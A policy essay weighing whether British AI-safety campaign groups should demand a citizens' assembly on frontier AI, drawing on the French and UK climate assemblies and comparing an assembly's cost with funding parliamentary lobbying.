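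Some people outside the protest groups also want assemblies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a report, produced after a one-day meeting of stakeholders, that advises the Scottish and UK governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, want an assembly that represents all of humanity, is independent of companies and governments, and helps set the speed of frontier AI. These proposals differ on who would call the assembly, what it would decide and who would have to obey it, and supporters would have to settle those differences as soon as a minister agreed to hold one.

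The demand has also had little public support on its own. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a parliamentary petition that closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. It closed before Pull the Plug existed, so a petition backed by an organised campaign might do better.

Assemblies appeal to lobbyists mainly as a source of evidence. Lobbyists already have polls, including one in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and speed. But an MP can reply that nobody asked the respondents what they would give up, an objection that is harder to make to an assembly's recommendations.

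The 2023 People's Panel on AI shows that an assembly's recommendations can get a hearing quickly. In the week of the Bletchley summit, its members gave a 15-minute presentation of their recommendations to an audience that included Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the trade body techUK. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) quotes one listener who called it the most important event of the week. Praise doesn't commit a company to anything, so a lobbyist would still have to ask the same people which recommendations they would support.

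An assembly can also produce evidence for opponents of regulation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a law on frontier AI has a 10 per cent chance of passing without an assembly, 20 per cent if an assembly backs strict limits and 5 per cent if it doesn't. An assembly then helps those lobbying for the law only if the chance that it backs strict limits is above one in three. ControlAI would need to estimate that chance and the effect of each result before asking for an assembly. It should also consider that the programme might leave out superintelligence, as the Swiss one apparently did. A minister could then cite the lack of a recommendation on superintelligence as evidence that ordinary people who had studied AI for days didn't consider it important.

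Protesters would benefit most from a favourable report that the government ignored. "Keep your promise" is a short slogan that people can support without understanding how computing power is measured. Former assembly members, who would be hard to dismiss as professional activists, could explain the demand to journalists. This only works if the government made a promise, so it wouldn't work for an assembly that a charity or campaign group convened by itself.

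### Waiting for the verdict

Ministers who want to delay legislation can announce an assembly and, for the next year, answer questions about legislation by saying that they mustn't pre-empt its recommendations. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament would find it awkward to object, especially if they had asked for the assembly.

Irish campaigners for abortion rights faced this problem in 2016, when the government referred the subject to a citizens' assembly. Many of them called this a delaying tactic. Protests continued, and in March 2017 thousands of people blocked a bridge in Dublin to demand a referendum. The next month the assembly recommended changing the law, and the referendum followed in May 2018. Protest and deliberation can evidently happen at the same time, though one case can't show how much either contributed. The delay harmed Irish women, but the question stayed the same. AI would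 change a lot over a similar period, so campaigners for an assembly on AI have more reason to demand temporary limits until the assembly reports.

Promising to accept an assembly's verdict is also difficult because campaigners may oppose it. Pull the Plug asks for binding decisions, so it can hardly reject one it dislikes. PauseAI would have to consider the possibility that 100 well-briefed citizens decide Britain should build frontier AI faster. A campaigner who believes this could kill everyone won't stop campaigning because of a vote. But if she accepts only the verdicts she agrees with, ministers can also ignore the ones they dislike.

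A party that loses an election accepts that the winner may govern but goes on arguing that the voters made a mistake. PauseAI could likewise accept an assembly's right to decide while campaigning for a new assembly when the evidence changes. But it couldn't then tell ministers that the public had not been properly consulted. That would be a real sacrifice for a group whose argument depends partly on polls showing that most people want AI to slow down.

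### The activist outside the room

Campaigners must also behave differently in an assembly, where they present their case alongside their opponents' and leave the members to judge, than on a march, which needs people who have already decided. The political theorist Iris Marion Young explored this conflict in *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001) through an imaginary dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The democrat thinks people in a political dispute should exchange reasons and look for an agreement everyone can accept. The activist thinks such discussions usually favour the powerful, and that people who want justice should spend their time opposing the powerful.

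Young's activist has four objections to deliberation. Powerful people often deliberate in private, without those their decisions affect. When deliberation is open to the public, people with money, time and connections are better able to take part. Even when access is fair, the discussion may cover only options that leave existing institutions unchanged. Finally, everyone in the room may unknowingly share assumptions that serve the powerful, so even a sincere agreement proves little.

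Choosing members by lottery addresses much of the first two objections, since it gives seats to people whom no minister would have invited, and organisers can pay them for their time. It does little to address the others. If the convener asks how Britain can get the most out of AI, members may never consider whether companies should build the most powerful systems at all. They may also assume that nobody can stop the technology, a belief that suits the companies racing to develop it. Protesters can challenge both the question and the assumption from outside, so they have a good reason to keep marching after an assembly begins.

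Companies can also raise these objections. An assembly whose organisers come from Pull the Plug, for example, might offer only restrictive options and assume that big technology companies are untrustworthy. Young was concerned with groups that face entrenched disadvantages, but her activist's questions about who sets the agenda are useful whichever side asks them.

She does not choose between discussion and protest. She thinks that people who oppose injustice need both but can rarely do them at the same time, so one tends to crowd out the other. The February organisers did both a few hours apart. They chanted outside Meta that they didn't trust it, then welcomed respectful disagreement over hot food. One organisation would find it harder to do both over several months. Different groups could divide the work, with PauseAI marching for its answer while a neutral body ran the assembly. Pull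 the Plug would have to choose between the two roles, since voters might not trust it to run a fair assembly in a week when it was also disrupting a company's event.

### When may a deliberative democrat apply pressure?

Pull the Plug disrupts events. Formosa Deportiva reports that in the autumn of 2026, three of its activists entered a London hotel where a senior Nvidia executive was due to address a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while the third filmed, and staff or security wrestled them out. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram. These tactics raise the question of whether a group that wants reasoned decisions about AI can consistently shout down the people it wants to reason with.

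Archon Fung argues in *Deliberation before the Revolution* (2005) that a committed deliberative democrat may sometimes turn to pressure, much as someone loyal to the law may commit civil disobedience to correct an injustice. He sets four conditions. She must still aim to settle disputes by argument, assume that her opponents are willing to argue in good faith until they show otherwise, and make reasonable efforts to persuade them before trying anything else. Any pressure she then uses should be in proportion to how far they have refused to deliberate.

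British ministers discuss AI in written answers, debates and committee hearings, but they have not agreed to an assembly. On Fung's conditions, this would justify a legal march for an assembly, and perhaps a brief interruption, more easily than a long blockade. The technology companies are a harder case, because some of them lobby governments in private, which is a reason to demand a public hearing. But Pull the Plug began campaigning only in early 2026, and a few months is a short time to exhaust persuasion. Its defenders could answer that AI is moving too fast to wait, but all campaigners think their cause is urgent, so an exception for urgency would excuse nearly all of them from trying persuasion first.

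Fung's conditions apply to people who accept the deliberative ideal. Pull the Plug fits that description much more clearly than PauseAI, which wants a particular result and avoids disruption for tactical reasons. The two groups could therefore make the same decision about one protest for different reasons, and then disagree about the next. Each disruption by Pull the Plug makes it harder for PauseAI to defend another joint march to its own members.

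### Will the companies take part?

An assembly also needs evidence from the people it may vote to restrict. *When the Forum Meets Interest Politics* (Carolyn Hendriks, 2006) compares how interest groups responded to four citizens' forums in Australia and Germany, on subjects including genetically modified food and a deposit on drinks containers. Some groups took part because a forum let them promote their views, improve their image or find out what the public thought. Others stayed away or tried to undermine the forum because they saw it as a threat to their existing influence. In the Australian dispute over container deposits, industry opponents of the scheme withdrew from the forum.

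An AI company with regular access to ministers has little to gain from an advisory assembly that ministers will probably ignore, though it might attend for the publicity. It has a lot to lose from a binding assembly. If ministers made clear that they would legislate on the results, staying away would become riskier, because members would hear the case for strict limits without the company's answer. Companies might then attend the assembly and lobby over the question it considers and the list of speakers.

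The same calculation applies to safety campaigners. ControlAI has spent two years winning over parliamentarians and might see an assembly as a risk to that work, whereas Pull the Plug has few insider allies to lose. PauseAI might take part if the programme included a fair session on loss of control, and boycott the assembly if the organisers refused to include one. If a group boycotts an assembly, the members don't hear the evidence that the group thinks is missing. But a group that takes part in a badly designed assembly makes the result look fairer than it is, so each group should decide, before it is invited, which terms it would refuse.

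### A worked example

Suppose campaign groups combine the three strategies in 2027. In January they agree to ask for an assembly on one question: under what conditions, if any, should Britain allow companies to train AI systems more capable than today's? ControlAI takes the request to its supporters in Parliament. It asks for a fixed date for the government's response and for work on an AI bill to continue in the meantime. PauseAI and Pull the Plug hold a march for the same thing.

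Ministers may refuse to call an assembly. Burnham has said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to the Prime Minister's Office, and he may think a cabinet committee is enough. Ministers might find it more tempting to agree but change the question, for example to how AI can improve public services, and campaigners would then lose control of the assembly's subject. Parliamentary committees might call an assembly if ministers wouldn't, as they did for Climate Assembly UK, but they can't commit the government to anything.

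Climate Assembly UK took about 15 months from commission to final report, with some disruption from the pandemic. At that pace, if ministers accept in March 2027, the AI assembly would report in June 2028, too late for the international compact that Burnham wants to agree in 2027. An assembly as short as the Swiss one could report in time, but its members would have only four days for a much harder question.

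While the assembly meets, ControlAI and the companies both give evidence. PauseAI can keep marching past the companies' offices but should stay away from the venue, because the losing side could later claim that a crowd had intimidated the members. Whatever the members recommend, campaigners then need a procedure like Ireland's that forces the government to answer. According to the Institute for Government, recommendations there go to a dedicated parliamentary committee, which reports to the government. Ministers can reject any of them but must give reasons, and they set a timetable for those they accept.

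If the assembly recommends a licence for every large training run, ControlAI can ask each MP to commit to that recommendation by name. Protesters march again only if ministers reject it or miss their own deadline. That protest may be small, since people who marched to stop superintelligence might not travel to London for a licensing scheme. Ministers could also accept a dozen easy recommendations, reject the licence and describe their response as largely positive.

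The assembly might instead reject any new limits. ControlAI would then have to explain to its parliamentary supporters why they should still back a ban after the public process it requested had rejected one. Pull the Plug asked for a binding decision, so it would be committed to a policy that some of its members joined to prevent. PauseAI would probably march anyway. Marching to company offices would be more consistent than marching to Downing Street, because PauseAI could still ask chief executives to stop voluntarily without asking ministers to overrule the assembly.

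## Can an assembly break a deadlock?

Campaigners with and without access to ministers can get stuck in a way that suits officials. Suppose a lobbyist meets a minister every few months. She thinks companies should stop training more powerful AI systems, but she asks only for compulsory incident reports because the minister may not invite her back if she demands a halt. A protester has no access to lose, so he demands the halt. The minister tells the lobbyist that her idea needs a consultation, dismisses the protester as an extremist, and tells journalists that the public hasn't made up its mind.

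None of the three gains by changing first. If the lobbyist asks for more, she risks her access. If the protester asks for less, he loses the supporters who want a halt. If the minister acts, he takes on a rich industry without knowing whether voters will back him.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies think one could end this deadlock, roughly as follows:

1. The lobbyist, the protester and the government agree on a question. Neither campaigner has to endorse the other's demand, since both are only asking for a hearing.
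2. Both give evidence, and so do their opponents. The protester has to defend the details of a halt under questioning. The lobbyist can say what she really thinks, because she is answering the members' questions and not making a demand of the minister.
3. The members vote. The result belongs to neither campaigner, and a minister who still says that the public is undecided has to explain why this well-briefed sample of it doesn't count.
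4. The government replies by a date it promised in advance, with reasons for anything it rejects. The lobbyist can raise the reply at her next meeting without sounding radical, because she is only asking the minister to keep his word.

The minister also benefits, because he can present a strict law as the assembly's idea. The climate group Extinction Rebellion, which campaigned for an assembly, calls this "political cover", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2020). The same article quotes a columnist who describes it as a way for politicians to shift responsibility for unpopular policies onto people who won't have to deal with the consequences.

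The national climate assemblies in France and Britain offer a partial test of whether an assembly can break a deadlock. Both followed protests and reported in 2020. But politicians set the question in each case, so neither shows what happens when rival campaigners agree on the question first.

### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

In 2018 the French government tried to raise its carbon tax, and protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country until it dropped the increase. Many of them depended on their cars and saw the tax as a charge on people with no alternative. President Emmanuel Macron now faced some protesters who wanted faster cuts in emissions and others who refused to pay for them. Berghmans (2024), of the French policy institute IDDRI, describes the Citizens' Convention on Climate as a response to both a democratic crisis and a climate one. Macron announced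 the Convention on 25 April 2019, after a national consultation called the Great Debate, according to Terra Nova (2020), a think tank whose director co-chaired the Convention's governance committee.

The organisers recruited 150 people by lottery and matched them to the population on age, sex, education, region, type of settlement and employment. The prime minister asked the members how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Their budget was nearly ten times that of the British assembly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). They worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and industry. Technical experts advised them throughout, and a team of lawyers turned their ideas into draft legal text.

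Macron had promised that the Convention's proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in Parliament or straight into regulations. Taken literally, this meant only that the proposals would arrive unaltered, and Parliament could still have voted them all down. It was also unclear which proposals the promise covered. Macron had spoken of whatever came out of the Convention, but Terra Nova's summary mentions only the most fully developed proposals. At the first session, the prime minister had to explain that the government and Parliament would still have a say, and Berghmans thinks one could argue that they should.

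On 21 June 2020 the members adopted their report with 95 per cent in favour, according to the Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2020). That figure may overstate their agreement. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, by researchers who observed the debates, describes a process so focused on consensus that it left little room for dissent. The 149 proposals included compulsory energy renovation of homes, a ban on advertising for highly polluting products, a crime of "ecocide" for severe environmental damage, and a climate clause in the constitution. They did not include a higher carbon tax, so the Convention bypassed the original dispute without settling it.

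Macron replied eight days later. He rejected three proposals and promised to pass on the other 146 without filter, as Natura Sciences (2021) reports. Ministers later described a looser commitment. One, Marc Fesneau, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that all 146 would appear in some form in regulation, law or the budget, in France or at European level. A proposal could appear in some form and still lose most of its content. Ministries, lobbyists and members of Parliament then negotiated over the details, and only about 40 appeared in the climate bill of February 2021. DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) describes the anger at the government for leaving out more than half of the proposals, though the government had put some of the others into decrees and the budget.

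Estimates of how much France adopted differ. The government claimed in February 2021 that it had carried out 75 proposals and was working on 71, which adds up to all those Macron had accepted. The climate consultancy Carbone 4 counted at the end of the legislative process and found that only 18 had survived "as is". Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, looked at the longer term and found that France had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations, and another 51 per cent in a modified form. The table converts their percentages into numbers of recommendations, assuming that they apply to all 149.

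| Who counted | Carried out | Changed, partial or under way | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 75 | 71 | 3 |
| Carbone 4 | 18 | 105 | 26 |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | About 30 | About 76 | About 43 |

The middle column is the largest in both independent counts, and it mixes very different outcomes. The members wanted a carbon score on all consumer products and services, and the bill made it part of a broader environmental label. According to the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Tableau du Groupe d’appui* (2021), two experts who advised the members on this change saw an advantage in it, because a label that covers only carbon can favour products that do other kinds of damage. Ecocide also counts as modified, but the government weakened that proposal by making ecocide a lesser offence instead of a crime.

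About 120 of the 150 members met again online at the end of February 2021 and rated the government's response. They gave it 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their proposals, and 2.5 for how close its decisions would bring France to the 40 per cent target in a fair way. Its response on ecocide got 2.7. The highest mark, 6.1, went to the proposed climate clause in the constitution, on which Macron had proposed a referendum. The Senate later blocked it.

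The Convention left the original conflict unresolved and created a new one between the government and 150 well-informed citizens. One member, William Aucant, complained that there were now two projects, the members' and the government's, and wrote a climate pledge for the public to sign. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the episode a cautionary tale about a promise the state couldn't keep. French officials seem to have drawn the same lesson. When they called a third convention in 2025, on schools, its chair told members on the first day that they would not be writing the law.

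But the members still gave 7.7 out of 10 to the idea that citizens' conventions improve French democracy, and 6 out of 10 to the usefulness of their own against climate change. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that several of the recommendations had not been part of the political debate before the Convention. Their most discouraging finding for people who want binding limits on AI is that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation.

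### Climate Assembly UK

In 2019, climate protesters in Britain wanted the government to act faster. Extinction Rebellion wanted the country to reach net zero by 2025, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. That June, the government set a legal target of 2050. The Commons committees behind Climate Assembly UK asked the assembly's members how to meet that target, not whether the date should be earlier.

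The 108 members of Climate Assembly UK met for three weekends in Birmingham and, once the pandemic began, three online. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), a study commissioned by Parliament, describes how the organisers tried to keep the evidence balanced. Four experts planned the programme, and a 19-member panel that included the CBI, the employers' federation, commented on their choice of speakers. Before each talk, the organisers told members whether the speaker was an "informant", who had to cover alternative views fairly, or an "advocate", who could argue for one. An assembly on AI could label speakers the same way, which would let a company executive and a PauseAI volunteer both make their case without pretending to be neutral.

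The subject was too big for the time available. The organisers divided members into three groups, one on travel, one on the home, and one on food, land and shopping, and each group voted mainly on its own subject. Some members disliked appearing to support recommendations they had never discussed. Another member refused to take part in a vote because he did not feel the options were his.

The final report, published in September 2020, was 556 pages long and contained more than 50 recommendations. Members wanted to end sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–35. In the housing group, 86 per cent supported a ban on new gas boilers from 2030 or 2035. In the travel group, 80 per cent supported taxes on flying that increase as people fly more often and further, but the group still preferred a future in which passenger numbers grow by 25 to 50 per cent by 2050. The assembly didn't recommend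 reaching net zero before 2050.

The government welcomed the report, and the energy minister promised a point-by-point response. By July 2021 she had dropped the idea, according to the House of Commons' *Climate Assembly UK* (2021), in which the business committee asked her to keep her promise. That September, a year after the assembly had reported, the government refused to do so, according to The ICON's *Government responds to BEIS Committee’s Climate Assembly report*. The committee's chair, Darren Jones, the MP who called for a treaty on superintelligence in 2026, urged ministers to stop "kicking the can down the road". Ministers had also proposed cutting air passenger duty, although the assembly wanted frequent flyers to pay more, according to edie's *UK Government ‘not taking the public’s views on net-zero transition into account’*.

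The committees that commissioned the assembly weren't ready for its report either. Elstub and colleagues interviewed their chairs and senior staff in autumn 2020. One chair admitted that the chairs had never met to decide what to do next. A general election in December 2019 had replaced many of the MPs who had wanted the assembly, and some of the newcomers cared less about net zero. Interviewees mostly expected to use the report as background, or to confirm what other evidence already suggested. Dividing the members into groups also weakened the results. One interviewee found it hard to impress a minister with a recommendation on which only 36 or 37 people had voted.

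The assembly did have some effect. Several committees cited it when they opened inquiries, and the principle of a fair transition appeared in the government's energy policy. In a survey of civil servants, about two-thirds of respondents said they planned to use the recommendations, though they may not have done so. In November 2020 the government also announced an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, but it had already been consulting on bringing the date forward. Stephen Elstub, who led the evaluation, later described the assembly's influence on the committees as "agenda-setting" at best, in a piece for WFD, a British body that supports parliaments abroad.

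Few voters knew enough about the assembly to complain. In three national surveys during 2020, between 37 and 42 per cent of people said they knew nothing about it, and more than four in five had not followed it. One civil servant told the evaluators that ministers would find the recommendations harder to ignore if the public knew about them. Yet Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2025) found broad support in Britain for assemblies on climate policy, even among some people who aren't concerned about climate change.

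### What makes a government respond

The French Convention had more effect than the British assembly, probably in large part because of who called it. A French president can have a bill drafted and put it to Parliament, while a Commons committee can only question the ministers who do. In 2020, the Carnegie Endowment similarly described the French Convention as a political chamber and the British assembly as a source of information for one. France also spent far more and gave the Convention's members lawyers, so the comparison can't show how much the convener's power mattered on its own.

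The convener also needs to ask about the matter in dispute. Britain's assembly couldn't have settled the argument about how fast to cut emissions, because the committees had asked only how to meet the existing target date. A narrow question helps too. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded better to more detailed recommendations, and those are easier to write about one subject than about travel, food and housing at once. In Ireland, an assembly helped end a long deadlock over abortion. Its question was narrow, and the final decision went to a referendum.

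Finally, the government needs a deadline for its reply. In 2021 Alan Renwick, a political scientist at University College London, recommended to the Commons business committee that ministers answer every recommendation and give reasons for each refusal, that the committee monitor what they did, and that the assembly meet again that September to hear the replies (*Written evidence submitted by Dr Alan Renwick*, opening summary). The French members had already held such a meeting, and the low marks they gave their government made headlines. By contrast, British ministers could let their promise lapse because nobody had set a date for keeping it. Giraudet (2022) and other observers of the French Convention also want stronger rules for following up an assembly's proposals.

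A deadline for responding to an assembly works best when the government makes a modest promise. Macron replied quickly, but he had led members to expect that their proposals would reach Parliament unchanged, so they judged every compromise against that expectation. If he had promised only to answer each proposal by a certain date, he could have kept his word, and members would have had less reason to feel betrayed. This is relevant to Pull the Plug, which wants ministers to make an even bigger promise than Macron's by agreeing to binding assemblies.

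### Who is deadlocked over AI?

AI campaigners in Britain only partly fit the pattern of cautious insiders and radical outsiders. ControlAI's public statement is cautious, but the group campaigns openly for a ban on superintelligence and still gets meetings. It wants much the same result as PauseAI, so an assembly would have little to settle between them.

Ministers would also struggle to claim that the public is undecided about regulation, since polls show strong support for it. They could more plausibly say that the public hasn't considered the downsides, and an assembly could help with that. Their stronger objection is that Britain doesn't control the technology. Patel and Wilson argue that power over AI lies at the global level, with a handful of companies and with states competing to dominate the field. If the deadlock is between the US, China and the companies, an assembly of 100 people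 in Birmingham can't break it.

Climate assemblies face a version of this problem. Half of the travel group in Climate Assembly UK made it a priority for Britain to influence the rest of the world on air travel, particularly the United States and China. Cutting British emissions slightly reduces warming whatever other countries do, but a British ban on superintelligence might achieve nothing unless other countries copied it. An American president who wants to win a race to build it has no obvious reason to care what a British assembly recommended.

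A global assembly would suit the problem better, but it has no powerful convener. None of the countries that Patel and Wilson name as backers of their Global Citizens' Assembly is home to a leading AI company. The United States and China could together promise to respond to its recommendations, but if they were willing to do that, they would already be close to negotiating directly.

The other difficulty is time. The French Convention delivered its report almost 14 months after Macron announced the assembly, and the climate law followed 14 months after that. If Britain had announced an assembly on AI in October 2025 and kept to the same timetable, its members would report in December 2026. The government would have chosen their question before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and they would report to a different prime minister from the one who set up the assembly. A law based on their work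 would arrive in early 2028.

### Questions Britain can settle alone

Supporters can reply that many decisions about AI remain national. Parliament can decide whether a company must let the AI Security Institute test a model before anyone in Britain may use it. It can also decide who pays when an AI system causes damage, and how much electricity data centres may take from the grid. These rules would apply to American and Chinese companies that want to do business in Britain, wherever they train their models.

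The question about testing would suit an assembly well, because it involves a trade-off that pollsters rarely ask about. If the institute could block a release, a company might launch its best models in Britain months late or not at all. Members could hear from the companies how long the delay would be and from the institute what testing might catch, then decide how long a delay the extra safety is worth. This would take far less time than planning how to decarbonise a whole country.

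An assembly could also advise Burnham on what to insist on in the Manchester Compact, his planned G20 agreement on AI safety, and what Britain should be prepared to give up for it. He has the power to act on that advice, and the G20 timetable would give him a deadline for responding. Other governments could still refuse his terms, but he would know which concessions a well-informed group of voters would accept.

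None of this would satisfy PauseAI, which wants companies everywhere to stop building more powerful systems. An assembly on testing would decide only what happens to a model after training. ControlAI might still support such an assembly, because a right to test models would give the government a power it lacks today. PauseAI could reasonably answer that the government would then claim to have dealt with AI.

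## What an assembly costs and what else the money could buy

Judging by two recent ones, a national citizens' assembly in Britain costs between £500,000 and £1 million. PauseAI UK could run for at least five years on that money. Whether an assembly is worth the money therefore depends partly on who pays and what they would otherwise spend it on.

### Where the money goes

Organisers have to send thousands of letters and run the lottery, then pay the members, feed them and put them up in hotels. They also need rooms, facilitators, speakers, staff and some money to follow up on the recommendations.

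In April 2023, the French government published an itemised list of the costs of its Citizens' Convention on Climate. It was replying to *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a written question from Sitzenstuhl, a member of the lower house.

| Item | Cost | Share of listed items |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | €2,091,582 | 36% |
| Cleaning, set-up, insurance and other logistics | €852,702 | 15% |
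| Short-term contracts and staff allowances | €837,815 | 14% |
| Members' travel, hotels and meals | €814,288 | 14% |
| Communication | €499,672 | 9% |
| Members' pay | €489,220 | 8% |
| Lottery | €282,423 | 5% |

These items add up to €5,867,702. The government gave the total as €5,974,675 and did not explain the difference.

Facilitation cost more than four times as much as the members' pay. Members received the same €86.04 a day as French jurors, plus €10.03 an hour if they lost earnings. This came to about €3,260 each over the Convention, including the final session in February 2021. Their pay, travel and the lottery together made up 27 per cent of the listed costs, so halving the number of members would have saved only about 14 per cent, or somewhat more if the organisers had also hired fewer facilitators.

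The cost breakdown has no separate line for evidence or follow-up, although the final session, where members graded the government's response, was follow-up. It also seems to leave out regular salaries. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the state body that hosted the Convention, had about 50 permanent staff working on it, but the staff line lists only allowances and short contracts. The full cost to the state was probably higher.

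France's next convention, on end-of-life care, cost an estimated €4.7 million, according to a report to the Senate's finance committee (Bilhac 2023, *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)*). The council saved €0.3 million by using five of its own staff as facilitators, but it failed to negotiate train and hotel prices and spent an extra €0.68 million on looking after members.

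### Three assemblies and their funders

| | Members | Cost | Cost per member | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 108 | £520,000 | £4,800 | House of Commons and two foundations |
| People's Panel on Digital ID, 2026 | 120 | £800,000 | £6,700 | Cabinet Office |
| French climate convention, 2019–21 | 150 | €5.97 million | €39,800 | The French state |

The House of Commons paid £120,000 towards Climate Assembly UK. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation and the European Climate Foundation each added £200,000, with no say over how the assembly was designed or run. These contributions total £520,000. Sustain's *New Citizens' Assembly to discuss climate crisis* (2019) gave the same total two months before the members first met, so the figure is a budget, not a final account. At €1.15 to the pound, France spent about seven times as much per member on its own assembly.

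The digital ID panel gives a more recent price for an assembly on technology. The Cabinet Office hired the research company Ipsos to run seven workshops, some online and some in person, and the Sortition Foundation to recruit the members (*People's Panel on Digital ID*, 2026). In March the minister, Frith, expected the panel to cost about £630,000 (*Proof of Identity*, 2026). By July the government had spent £800,000 on it, according to internal data in PoliticsHome's *Government Spent £15m On Digital ID Before Policy Was Scrapped* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same things. When an MP asked in June how much was budgeted for travel and hotels, Frith confirmed that the government would pay for them but gave no amount.

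The Institute for Government describes the panel as part of an attempt to salvage an unpopular policy. Burnham scrapped digital ID in July, so the government had paid for advice on a scheme that no longer existed. An assembly on AI would run the same risk if ministers changed their minds or were replaced while it was still meeting.

Assemblies on AI are harder to price. Connected by Data (2024) claims that its 11-member People's Panel on AI learned quickly and "for relatively little cost", but gives no figure. At Climate Assembly UK's cost per member, the panel would have cost about £53,000. This is probably too low, because a small panel still needs a programme, speakers and someone to run it.

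### What the campaigns live on

In spring 2026 PauseAI UK put the cost of all its staff and activities at around £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global, the federation's central organisation, had paid for everything until then and could keep paying only until the end of June.

PauseAI Global was short of money too. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, which is less than Climate Assembly UK cost (at $1.30 to the pound). In an appeal that summer, it said its money would run out in October. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to hire organisers and a policy director, or about $3.5 million to run paid campaigns and give its chapters roughly ten times as much support. Maxime Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

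The outcome of the appeal is unclear. PauseAI UK marched in London in November, after both deadlines had passed, so the group still existed. But volunteers can organise a march, and it doesn't show that anyone's salary is secure.

ControlAI is larger, with fewer than 15 staff in early 2026. Andrea describes its budget only as small "compared to the scale of the problem". ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026) estimates that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10 per cent chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about 30 per cent. One reader replied that the group was "enormously overestimating" its chances and asked to see its forecasting record. A British assembly would cost little more than 1 per cent of a year's budget at ControlAI's preferred scale, but it would be an enormous expense for PauseAI UK.

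### One assembly or five years of lobbying?

If an assembly costs £500,000 and a full-time advocate costs £80,000 a year, the money for one assembly would pay for 6.25 years of an advocate's work. At ControlAI's rate of 31 parliamentary supporters per advocate per year, that would bring in about 194 supporters.

The two prices can be replaced with real ones. Climate Assembly UK cost £520,000. The right price for an advocate would be what ControlAI spends on one, but since it gives no figure, the calculation borrows PauseAI UK's £100,000. That is generous for one lobbyist, because it covers a whole organisation with a director, a deputy director and a programme of events. The calculation also assumes that:

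- the donor could spend the assembly money on lobbying instead;
- new advocates would do as well as ControlAI's first three;
- they would need no other staff;
- a supporter in the Lords or the Welsh Senedd counts as much as an MP.

| | Assembly price | Years of work bought | Supporters per year of work | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | £500,000 | 6.25 | 31 | 194 |
| Climate Assembly UK's price | £520,000 | 5.2 | 31 | 161 |
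| The same, counting all ControlAI staff | £520,000 | 5.2 | 6.3–10.4 | 33–54 |
| Digital ID panel's price | £800,000 | 8 | 31 | 248 |
| The same, counting all ControlAI staff | £800,000 | 8 | 6.3–10.4 | 50–83 |

The third and fifth rows assume that advocates need colleagues. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees while it recruited its 125 supporters, but only about three of those employees worked on lobbying British politicians. The others made that work easier, for example by running the mailing list and talking to journalists. But some also worked on other countries, so counting all of them overstates the staff needed. The true figure is probably between 33 and 161.

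The result is also smaller without the last assumption. If new supporters were split among the legislatures in the same proportions as the first 125, only about 59 of the 161 would be MPs.

### Why the next supporter costs more

Even the figure of 161 holds only if recruitment never gets harder. By spring 2026 ControlAI was gaining only about five supporters a month, or 20 a year for each of its three advocates. At that rate, £520,000 would pay for recruiting 104 supporters, and fewer once the cost of other staff is included.

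The number of MPs is also limited, and each can sign only once. ControlAI wins over about half of the politicians it briefs, so gaining 161 more supporters would take roughly 330 more briefings, twice as many as it held in Britain in its first 16 months. It would have to brief politicians who have so far ignored its invitations or not yet received one. García Martínez usually had a colleague with her, so a new advocate working alone might not match the average.

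ControlAI expects the opposite. When a reader asked how well its third, fourth and fifth hires in the United States would do, it replied that new staff inherit a tested method and a list of existing supporters, which the first hire lacked. That is plausible for early hires in a new country, but ControlAI's own odds imply diminishing returns at a larger scale. The first $50 million a year buys 10 percentage points, or one for every $5 million, while the next $450 million buys another 20, or one for every $22.5 million.

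### Supporters and recommendations

ControlAI writes its statement before anyone signs it, so every signature supports a position ControlAI chose. Nobody can choose what an assembly will recommend, but politicians who want to know what informed voters would accept will learn more from an assembly than from a list of colleagues who signed the statement.

Cost per recommendation isn't a useful measure of value for money. Climate Assembly UK made just over 50 recommendations at about £10,000 each, but splitting each one in two would have halved that figure without changing the advice.

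A donor who wants a law can instead compare how much each option raises the law's chances. Take the invented odds used earlier for a law on frontier AI: 10 per cent without an assembly, 20 per cent if an assembly backs strict limits and 5 per cent if it doesn't. If the assembly has a 60 per cent chance of backing them, holding it raises the law's chances to 14 per cent. For this donor, the assembly is the better choice only if £520,000 of lobbying would add less than four percentage points. Nobody knows either number, but the two can be compared directly. A donor who mainly wants the public to have a say would value either verdict and might pay for the assembly anyway.

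### How the payer changes the answer

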